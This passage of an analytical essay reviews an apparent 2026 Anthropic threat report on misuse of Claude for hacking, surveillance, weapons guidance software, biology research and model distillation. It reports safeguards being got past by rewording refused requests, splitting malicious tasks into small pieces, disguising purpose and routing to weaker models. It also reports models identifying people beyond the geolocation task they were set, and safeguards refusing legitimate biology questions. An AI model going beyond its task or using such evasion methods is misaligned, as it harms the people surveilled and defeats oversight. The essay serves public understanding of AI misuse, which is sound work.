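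The report's best example is probably GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist who seems to have worked alone. This person attacked 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist then built a search engine containing tens of millions of rows of stolen data, where people could search by name for individuals affiliated with a political movement.

Yet Anthropic also wrote that "the attacks themselves are familiar", and listed methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. The two statements are compatible if sophistication means the amount of skilled work behind an operation rather than the novelty of its methods. Sending a fake login page to one office is crude, but sending them to dozens of organisations with custom tools, and then sorting all the data those organisations hold, used to suggest a large and well-funded staff.

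Microsoft's findings support Anthropic's description of the methods as familiar. Microsoft wrote that one of the phishing techniques in the hotel campaign did not appear "fundamentally novel", and that Midnight Blizzard had used it since August 2024. In an April report, Microsoft (2026) had described another Russian group, Forest Blizzard, that redirected people's internet traffic through hijacked home and office routers. If anything, Anthropic slightly overstates how familiar the attacks were. The activist got into websites mainly through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, and the Changsha group also discovered unknown flaws.

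Anthropic's heading for this argument, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", is less well supported. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* made much the same claim. To show this, Anthropic would need attackers who clearly lacked skill. GTG-20006 probably works for an intelligence service, and at least one of the Changsha students had worked in security. Anthropic doesn't name the activist or describe the person's training. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates come closest to being unskilled, because they often did not understand the systems they had entered. Overall, the cases are better evidence that a few capable people can now do the work of many than that beginners can carry out sophisticated attacks.

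The claim also matters less for attribution than it may seem, because Anthropic and Microsoft recognised the Russian group by its language, methods and victims, not its skill. Those clues are still useful when AI does much of the work. They may become less useful, since a model can write in almost any language and could help one group imitate another. Anthropic suggests that intent now distinguishes states from criminals. That test works for spies who read diplomats' email and thieves who demand a ransom, but it works badly for the group in Changsha because its intent is the main unknown.

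### Chinese security bodies and their targets

In its surveillance cases, Anthropic describes four operations in China that used Claude to watch dissidents, religious groups and minorities.

| Operation | Main targets | Whom Anthropic suspects |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-14010 | Uyghurs in Syria and Uyghur journalists abroad | A contractor for Chinese state security |
| GTG-14020 | Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | An intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government |
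| GTG-14021 | Petitioners, rights defenders and activists overseas | City cyber police, a police academy student and a local state security bureau |
| GTG-14022 | Dissidents, minorities and foreign media | A contractor with government clients |

Anthropic had low confidence in its view of GTG-14010 and medium confidence in its view of GTG-14022. In both cases, it said it was unsure whether the person was a contractor or worked directly for the state. It gave no confidence level for the other two cases.

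The report's evidence comes mostly from what users typed. They used official templates and the security services' own jargon, and their targets matched the state's priorities, but a company preparing a sales demonstration might produce similar text. Stronger evidence is that one user in the religious affairs operation mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state, and that the cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database, which an outsider presumably couldn't reach.

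In the Syrian operation, someone who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units. Claude sorted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and picked out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator looked especially for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese authorities could pressure. Claude then wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone agreed to inform.

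The religious affairs operation compiled files on cardinals, church leaders and private citizens, including birth dates, scandals and anything else that might give the state leverage over them. The operators also gathered floor plans of religious sites. In its summary of trends, Anthropic says that a unit that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month, a claim Axios repeated. But Anthropic's fuller description doesn't include the earlier staffing or the monthly total, so it's unclear where the comparison comes from.

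GTG-14021 included the most direct threat to individuals. A police academy student had Claude name ten private citizens for what the security services call "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. The list may have been a student exercise, and Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone acted on it. The state security bureau asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and for details of Uyghur cultural venues in Turkey. The bureau also wrote a manual on using AI for this work.

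The GTG-14022 contractor used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into government briefings. One diligent employee could read that many, so Claude may have saved a salary without making much new surveillance possible. Jacob Klein of the Threat Intelligence team made a similar point about the surveillance cases in general, telling Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target.

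### One consultant's system for Mali

The Malian case differs because Claude built the surveillance system instead of doing the analyst's job. A consultant probably based in the capital, Bamako, used a single Claude subscription to create a platform called Lakana 360 for the country's state intelligence service.

According to Anthropic, the platform gathers call records, text messages and voice traffic from all three national mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards between them. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and try to identify people who are meeting in secret. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, the part of the system that compiles a file on any phone number no longer requires one by default.

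Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant from designing more of the platform with Claude. The ban did not affect the existing system because it runs on local machines with a different language model. Klein told Axios that other banned users have also moved to open-source models.

It is less clear how fully the platform works. Anthropic calls it "capable of" surveilling the networks in one passage but says it "monitors" the 25 million SIM cards in another. Anthropic doesn't say how many people the agency has looked up. The number of people affected is also uncertain, since some people have more than one SIM card. Basu counted the cards as phones. Traoré (2026), in *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l’utilisation de l'IA Claude*, was more careful, using the French conditional, which reporters use for claims they haven't confirmed.

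### Where the safeguards failed

Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the GTG-14021 operations. Claude at first refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user reworded the request, Claude produced the guidance that named the ten citizens. In another of these operations, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

Claude was better at refusing requests that openly described the harm. In the Syrian operation, it refused to help with covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas. It also refused explicit requests from two Iranian security units to profile people, but it helped with many of the programs they used for surveillance. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, who had more success after splitting the work into small pieces.

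Splitting up the work explains some of the failures, and it also helped the spies in the November 2025 report. It less easily explains the Malian case, in which the consultant wanted to remove a legal check from software that compiles files on people. That request ought to look suspicious even by itself, but Anthropic doesn't mention a refusal. Anthropic says it has used what it learned from these cases to improve detection and, for the Chinese police cases, model training, but it doesn't say how large the improvement was.

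### How others responded

Early articles on these cases by Axios, CyberScoop and Reuters quote no outside experts or rights groups. Anthropic cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch on detentions and abductions by Mali's security services. These sources show why such a platform would be dangerous, but they don't confirm that it exists.

China's foreign ministry commented on related disputes that week but did not address the surveillance cases. The day before Anthropic's report, it replied to American allegations about copied AI models (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). Four days after the report, it responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China’s AI development*, 2026).

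The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic makes claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them uncritically. The complaint is mostly fair for the Chinese operations and the Malian platform, but it is wrong about the hotel attacks, which two other companies had described before Anthropic did.

Outside evidence also gives some support to a smaller surveillance case. In June, Anthropic banned an account being used to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and linked the account to the company S2T. The system closely resembled a product in an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. The brochure makes it more believable that S2T would build such a system, but Anthropic is still the only source for the link between the company and the account.

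## Weapons and biology cases in the September 2026 report

The frontier red team published a companion to the threat report on the same day. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes new tests of two kinds of military work: finding people and writing the software that guides weapons. The tests are consistent with the real cases but aren't independent evidence, since the red team chose to test drone software partly because the Threat Intelligence team had caught people using Claude to write it.

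### Finding people

Intelligence agencies employ specialists called targeters to identify and locate people of interest. Much of the data they need is public or cheap to buy. Anthropic argues that secrecy protects people less than the cost of an analyst's time does, and that a model could reduce that cost to almost nothing.

In one test, models had to decide which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person and what role that person played. The red team built 200 tasks from posts about fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Claude Mythos Preview did best, and took about 11 minutes to assess a typical set of 37,000 words. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read that much. No human analyst attempted the tasks, so the comparison covers only speed. A model wrote the posts, and they don't read naturally, so the red team treats the scores mainly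 as a way to compare models.

Another test used 6,000 photographs from the website Flickr. The models had to guess where each was taken without searching the web or seeing location data. The red team compared the models with humans using published results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street-level images.

| | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
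| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr, Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | Not given |
| GeoGuessr, Master Division | 174 km | Not given |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr, Gold Division | 1,714 km | Not given |

Kimi K3 is a Chinese open-weights model, which means anyone can download it and run it without supervision.

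Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman" at locating outdoor photos. However, the players and the models saw different pictures. Players benefited from being able to look around the scene, but a random stretch of road may offer fewer clues than a holiday photo, since people tend to post photos of recognisable places. An error of 37 km is small enough to identify a region but not a house.

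The red team then gave models a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users in a 2010 dataset and asked where each user lived. The best median error was about 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. At least one model placed 135 users within a kilometre of home, but the red team thought 23 of those were mostly lucky guesses, which leaves 112 people, or about one in fifteen. Most of them had mentioned something explicit, such as a street or a university dormitory. The models located 17 from subtler clues, such as slang and local sports teams.

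The red team checked that the models had not memorised the dataset, and it restricted their web searches to protect the users' privacy. Someone without those restrictions might get better results. The models regularly tried to identify the users, even though the task was only to find where they lived.

### Simulated drones

In the weapons tests, a model wrote flight software for a simulated small drone, tested it, studied what went wrong and revised it. The model usually had 12 launches. The drone had to hit a vehicle, drop a weight on a target, or reach a destination when its satellite navigation was missing or false.

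Opus 5 was best at hitting vehicles. It hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80% of launches, a moving one in 47%, and one that blended into its surroundings in 8%. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. Across all settings, Opus 5 hit the target in 20% of launches, Mythos Preview in 13%, Mythos 5 in 10%, Kimi K3 in 1.6% and Sonnet 5 in 0.7%.

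Each setting had only 60 launches, from five separate attempts to write the software, so small differences mean little. Mythos Preview hit the moving car in 20% of launches and Mythos 5 in 17%, a difference of two launches. The score also includes a model's early failures, so it understates how well the final version of the software worked.

Performance on the other tasks also dropped as conditions got harder. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 landed nearly every weight within five metres of a stationary, marked target. When the target moved unpredictably in gusting wind, Opus 5 landed the weight that close in 28% of flights, and no other model did so in more than 7%. Every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route with accurate satellite navigation. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 finished within five metres about a third of the time. All the models did poorly when a false signal drifted slowly.

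The ranking of the models matters for policy because Anthropic keeps its Mythos models from the general public, while Opus 5, which was better at most of the drone work, is an ordinary commercial product. For Opus 5, Anthropic has to rely on new classifiers that block weapons requests, and it expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses. Kimi K3 has no such protection once someone has downloaded it, though it was much weaker at the harder tasks.

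The red team considers its results "a floor rather than a ceiling", since a real developer would also have the internet, colleagues and actual hardware to test. That is reasonable for the software, but the simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, and code that works in a simulation can fail in the field. No human engineers took the tests, so the scores don't measure uplift.

### The rocket in northern Yemen

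The threat report contains six cases of conventional weapons work. GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen, came closest to a working weapon. It had three programmes to develop a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, an extremely fast weapon that few countries have.

According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, partly because the group hid the software's purpose.

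The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had failed, which is how Anthropic knows about the apparent failure. Anthropic doesn't say where the launch took place, how far the rocket flew or whether the software was at fault. It says its view of the whole programme is limited, and it has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. For the two larger missile projects, it reports goals and designs but no launch.

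The red team's post refers to real actors "successfully using models for this kind of work". Those actors got software from Claude, but the only field test in the report seems to have failed.

Banning the accounts may not have set the group back much, because it had already built simulation tools that work offline and without Claude.

Anthropic doesn't name the group. Volz, in the *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and McPhillips, in the CNN report *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, both inferred that it belonged to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. The inference is sensible, but the published evidence is little more than the location and type of work.

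Investigators have traditionally studied such programmes through captured hardware. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* draws on more than 800 missile and drone parts recovered from ships in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, and finds that Iran has continued to supply the Houthis. Parts like these can show what the Houthis have and where it came from. Anthropic's records don't show what a group managed to build, but they do show what it was trying to learn, possibly years before there is any hardware to capture.

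Anthropic described only software work and a failed test, but some headlines went further, such as Harisi's (2026) *Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software to design and build guided weapons*. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) was more accurate.

### The drone swarm and the other four cases

GTG-27005, probably a small team of freelancers in Russia, wanted to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. It trained an image-recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine to tell enemy equipment from friendly equipment. It repeatedly used a location in Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine, for its demonstrations.

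The operation began in mid-May 2026. The team behind it tested its software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report any flights. That leaves the design far from a working swarm. In the red team's simulations, even the best model struggled to hit a single vehicle that was hard to see.

Anthropic could not verify the team's claim that it had money from Russia's defence ministry and two other state bodies. Anthropic linked the team to a regional university but did not consider it part of the Russian state. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic found had done only ordinary freelance work.

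| Operation | Based in | What Claude helped with | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-87001 | Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket and missiles | A test firing that apparently failed |
| GTG-27005 | Russia | Software for a drone swarm | Simulation and real circuit boards |
| GTG-17002 | China | Software for planning attacks on radar and air defences | Twelve versions, later set to a scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan |
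| GTG-17001 | China | A specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | A proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the software |
| GTG-27006 | Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | At least one order described as shipped |
| GTG-17003 | China | Briefings on foreign directed-energy weapons, such as high-power microwaves | Reports for senior officials, based on public information |

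The last two groups weren't developing weapons. The procurement case shows how hard such work is to detect, because businesses routinely ask suppliers for prices. The evidence of intent came from the buyer's own briefings, which described the aim as getting around European trade controls.

Anthropic linked the user behind the air-defence software to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. That user also ran another model on an internal network, so losing Claude may have been only an inconvenience. Anthropic could not attribute the anti-torpedo work to a specific organisation, though it thought the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer. Anthropic did not report whether the Chinese navy took up the proposal.

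### Five groups of scientists

Software that steers a missile has few peaceful uses, but research on a dangerous virus may be intended to produce a vaccine. All the people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote that "we do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their institutions, countries and techniques, and most details of the organisms and toxins, because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm.

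In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The project was gain-of-function research, which would give the virus new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further.

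The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and later had the platform send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude also went on to help edit documents from the chikungunya project.

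Another researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, or help someone create one. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked much of this work, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models had given mainly clerical help.

The much stronger Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifier allowed the work. In the last two cases, scientists used Claude for research on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical goals such as new painkillers. One scientist told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports. This could be concealment, but scientists also have ordinary reasons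 to be discreet about unpublished work.

Anthropic said its classifier let the toxin research through "by design". The classifier is intended to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, the same danger the earlier uplift trials were meant to measure. These users were experts studying new compounds, so it was not intended to block them.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, which breaches its terms whatever the research is for. This made enforcement simple because the company did not have to prove anything about weapons, but it also means the bans are not evidence that the research was illegitimate.

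Anthropic's reasoning about intent is harder to assess. The company argues that openly malicious users are usually unsophisticated, while skilled ones make their work look beneficial. It adds that scientists may not know the purpose of their own work, and cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. These claims are plausible, but if harmless-looking research may be a disguise, and an honest scientist may unknowingly be working for a weapons programme, almost nothing in a conversation with Claude could clear someone of suspicion.

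Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. To judge a researcher's purpose, he told the physician and journalist Céline Gounder (2026) for *Anthropic report: could AI + synthetic biology = bioweapons?*, he would want to know the researcher's publications, funding and institution, and whether the country has an active weapons programme. He said that the viruses in these cases are current public health threats, and that the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. He accepted that hiding one's identity can indicate a weapons programme, but said it can also mean that a scientist wants the best available tool.

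### What the headlines said

Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that institutions linked to hostile states do significant dual-use research and routinely get around the company's access controls. It wrote that they were not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

News coverage ranged from careful to wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* also treated the purpose as established. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* qualified the claim with "possible", as did Volz and McPhillips. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for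 biological weapons* reported that Anthropic wasn't alleging any intent to harm.

"Blocked" is also misleading. It fits the original chikungunya request, but Claude gave substantial help in the poxvirus and toxin cases before Anthropic banned anyone. Common Dreams quotes an NBC News report that Anthropic had blocked all the chikungunya researchers' attempts, but that account omits the later editing.

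McPhillips also wrote that Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity" in 30 days. Anthropic had searched activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and it described most of those efforts as ordinary civilian science. It didn't say how many of the rest were concerning.

Anthropic is partly responsible for the coverage, since it put the cases under the heading of biological misuse and presented them as the first such evidence shared by a private company. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official responsible for biological defence programmes, was an outside reviewer of the report before publication. He went further than the report did, telling Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Jacob Klein of the Threat Intelligence team was more cautious in the same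 article, saying that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

### The argument for vetted access

Classifiers cannot distinguish someone developing a medicine from someone developing a weapon if their requests look alike. Anthropic therefore concludes from the biology cases that its most advanced biological capabilities should be available only through trusted access programmes, which check who the users are and where they work. Filters would still restrict access to the most dangerous content.

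Anthropic also wants to retain data, because a worrying pattern may appear only across many conversations. The chikungunya platform had used a service that keeps no record of what users write, which hid much of the platform's activity.

The cases support the argument for data retention fairly well, but research conversations contain confidential work. Anthropic notes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that are useful for defence. Retaining these conversations could put off honest scientists who have valuable work to protect.

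The cases support vetting less clearly. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, so checking credentials would confirm that this person was a real scientist but not what the research was for. Vetting would largely mean deciding which countries and institutions to trust. Weber accepts this, and wants to limit access to trusted researchers and deny it to those in Russia, China and North Korea, which he says are developing prohibited biological weapons. An expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously was more sympathetic to the people this would exclude, and said the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help that American and European researchers get.

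Vetting by one company also does little if users can take a refused question to another. Anthropic says other developers have taken similar steps, but these are voluntary. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the attempts, but thought it a more serious problem that no American policy requires developers to test advanced models for biological risks at the national security level. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, similarly objected to relying on companies' goodwill and called for a legal ban on catastrophic uses of AI, according to Common Dreams.

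Scientists had been arguing with Anthropic about access for months. Silicon Canals reported that when Claude Fable 5 came out in June, it handed the question of what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease) to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, admitted that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Sørensen wrote in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that the limits had frustrated many people doing legitimate work, including hobbyists. A programme that checks institutions would not obviously help hobbyists, who may not belong to one.

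Anthropic set the limits because Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to block fewer harmless questions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted. That month Anthropic was also working with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*.

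Anthropic still advises against using its Fable models, including Fable 5.2, for professional biology. These models pass a large share of dual-use questions to an Opus model. This keeps Anthropic's strongest models from answering those questions, but it would not have prevented the poxvirus case, in which Opus 5 drafted the application in an hour.

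## Accusing Chinese AI companies of copying Claude

The September 2026 threat report ends by accusing seven Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. The alleged harm is mostly the copying itself rather than any use of Claude to harm other people. Anthropic, which makes the accusation, is also the alleged victim and a competitor of these companies.

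### Ordinary distillation and the illicit kind

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on answers from a "teacher" model. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told US senators in April that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Academics also distil commercial models, and most people accept this as long as the result won't compete with the original.

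Anthropic has no objection to any of this. It defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorization. The training method is the same, and the difference is whether the developer had permission and how it got access.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The accused companies mostly reached it through resellers, which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use keys stolen from real customers. This is one reason Anthropic's reports cover these cases alongside fraud and espionage. The studio behind the fake dating apps also used resellers, and Anthropic found that several of the AI companies shared the same networks. The other reason is that Anthropic argues copied models are a security threat.

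Toner describes the copying as a contractual violation of the terms of service, though she thinks some of it could count as improperly acquiring trade secrets. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, objects to the term "distillation attacks". According to a summary of his *The Distillation Panic* (2026), he thinks the term conflates a standard technique with abuses such as faking an identity.

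### From 16 million exchanges to 190 million

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

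In September, Anthropic gave much larger figures.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
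| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The totals cover very different periods, so the daily averages are more useful for comparing companies. Alibaba's total is over twelve times DeepSeek's, but its daily average is only about twice as high.

The counts also depend on what Anthropic had detected at the time. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure for an overlapping period is five times higher. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Either the campaign grew rapidly in the summer, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed.

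Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude. People who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model got Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, which could look like ordinary light use. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar to some users of coding tools.

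Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records. Anthropic gives no totals for either, so its figures leave out some of the alleged copying.

### How much did the student learn?

An exchange is one request and its answer, which may be a single line or a long computer program. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. He compared the resulting total with a set of about 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3, or train it further on selected examples. The same assumption can be applied to the September figure for Alibaba.

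| | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with the Olmo 3 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | About a tenth to a fifth |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16.4 million | 164 to 410 billion | 8 to 20 times |
| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 75 to 190 times |

Lambert considered DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible for a new model, but thought the other two companies' use could meaningfully improve one. Alibaba's total is far more than a developer would normally need. Lambert's later essay, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts.

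Most of Alibaba's exchanges therefore probably did not become separate training examples. If each programming task took 50 exchanges and Alibaba kept one finished task in ten, its 151 million exchanges would produce about 300,000 examples. These proportions are invented, but Anthropic's account of Zhipu makes similar ones plausible. Zhipu had more than 3 million exchanges with Claude over ten days and used most of them to clean up material it had already collected.

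Even 300,000 good examples might help a lot, so a smaller number doesn't show that the copying failed. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It has not published that research, and the size of the gain would depend on how good the student model already was.

Copied answers also help with only part of the training. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks itself and learns from the attempts that succeed. Another model's answers can give the new model a better starting point but can't replace this practice. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to copy, and that training on some models' answers unexpectedly makes the new model worse.

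A researcher at Zyphra, an American AI company, makes a similar argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) and points out that DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 reasoning model without copied examples to start it off. Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so the researcher has some interest in defending the practice. Toner, who has no such interest, also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

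American security agencies disagree. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the Chinese companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reports that the agencies based this view on the scale of the activity. But scale is better evidence of how much the companies wanted Claude's answers than of how much they gained from them. To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied data, and only the accused companies have both the models and the data.

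### Who was behind the accounts

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. In February it cited network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic published none of the underlying records.

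Other American developers have reported the same kind of activity. OpenAI wrote to a House committee about it on 12 February, and Google described it in a report on threats to its models. Mahmood testified to the same committee in April that xAI had also made such accusations. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies do this, and called Anthropic's February account the most detailed.

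The September advisory names five of the seven companies Anthropic accused, leaving out Xiaomi and SenseTime, and adds StepFun. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying the government ordered them. Their findings support Anthropic's but may not be fully independent, since the American companies hold most of the records. The claim that Chinese companies distil American models is well supported, but the exact counts and the story of Moonshot's relayed customers depend on Anthropic's account.

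The White House made a more specific claim that Anthropic's report doesn't support. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot on 22 July of distilling Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot sent most of its relayed requests to the older Opus models. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July.

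### What the companies and China said

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made no official statement by the day after the February accusations, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026). Alibaba did not respond to the *Global Times* in June. None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment in September.

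One Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, did answer the White House, joking on X that Moonshot must have trained a new model in the 15 days between the two releases (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable 5 had first appeared in June, so the gap was somewhat longer, but this is still a reasonable reply to the claim about Fable. It doesn't answer Anthropic's later claim about Opus. Shen also quotes AI experts who called the White House's accusations "political" and "reckless", and argued that copying a model's output isn't theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in it.

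China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller response in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. There is at least one public example. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot offers that model for anyone to download, so Thinking Machines did not need fake accounts to use it.

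*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, as saying that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" to hold back competitors. Anthropic added SenseTime to its accusations less than three months later.

### Is a copied model a security threat?

Anthropic argues that a copied model gets Claude's abilities without its safeguards. This is at least partly true, because the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations run on Anthropic's systems and aren't passed on to a model trained on Claude's answers. But a Chinese model trained without copying would lack them too, and its developer would still have to decide what it should refuse. So the missing safeguards are an argument against copying only if copying makes the model more capable of harm.

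Anthropic reports that in its own research, distilled models became better at dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. That is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with almost everything, but Anthropic gives no results that others could check.

Zhipu's campaign is more direct evidence. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Fable before releasing GLM 5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. Its employees then switched to another American company's model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results, because they thought both models had weaker safeguards. If this is right, at least one company deliberately sought a dangerous skill, and a model's safeguards can limit what other models learn from it. Anthropic doesn't report how good GLM 5.3 became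 at hacking.

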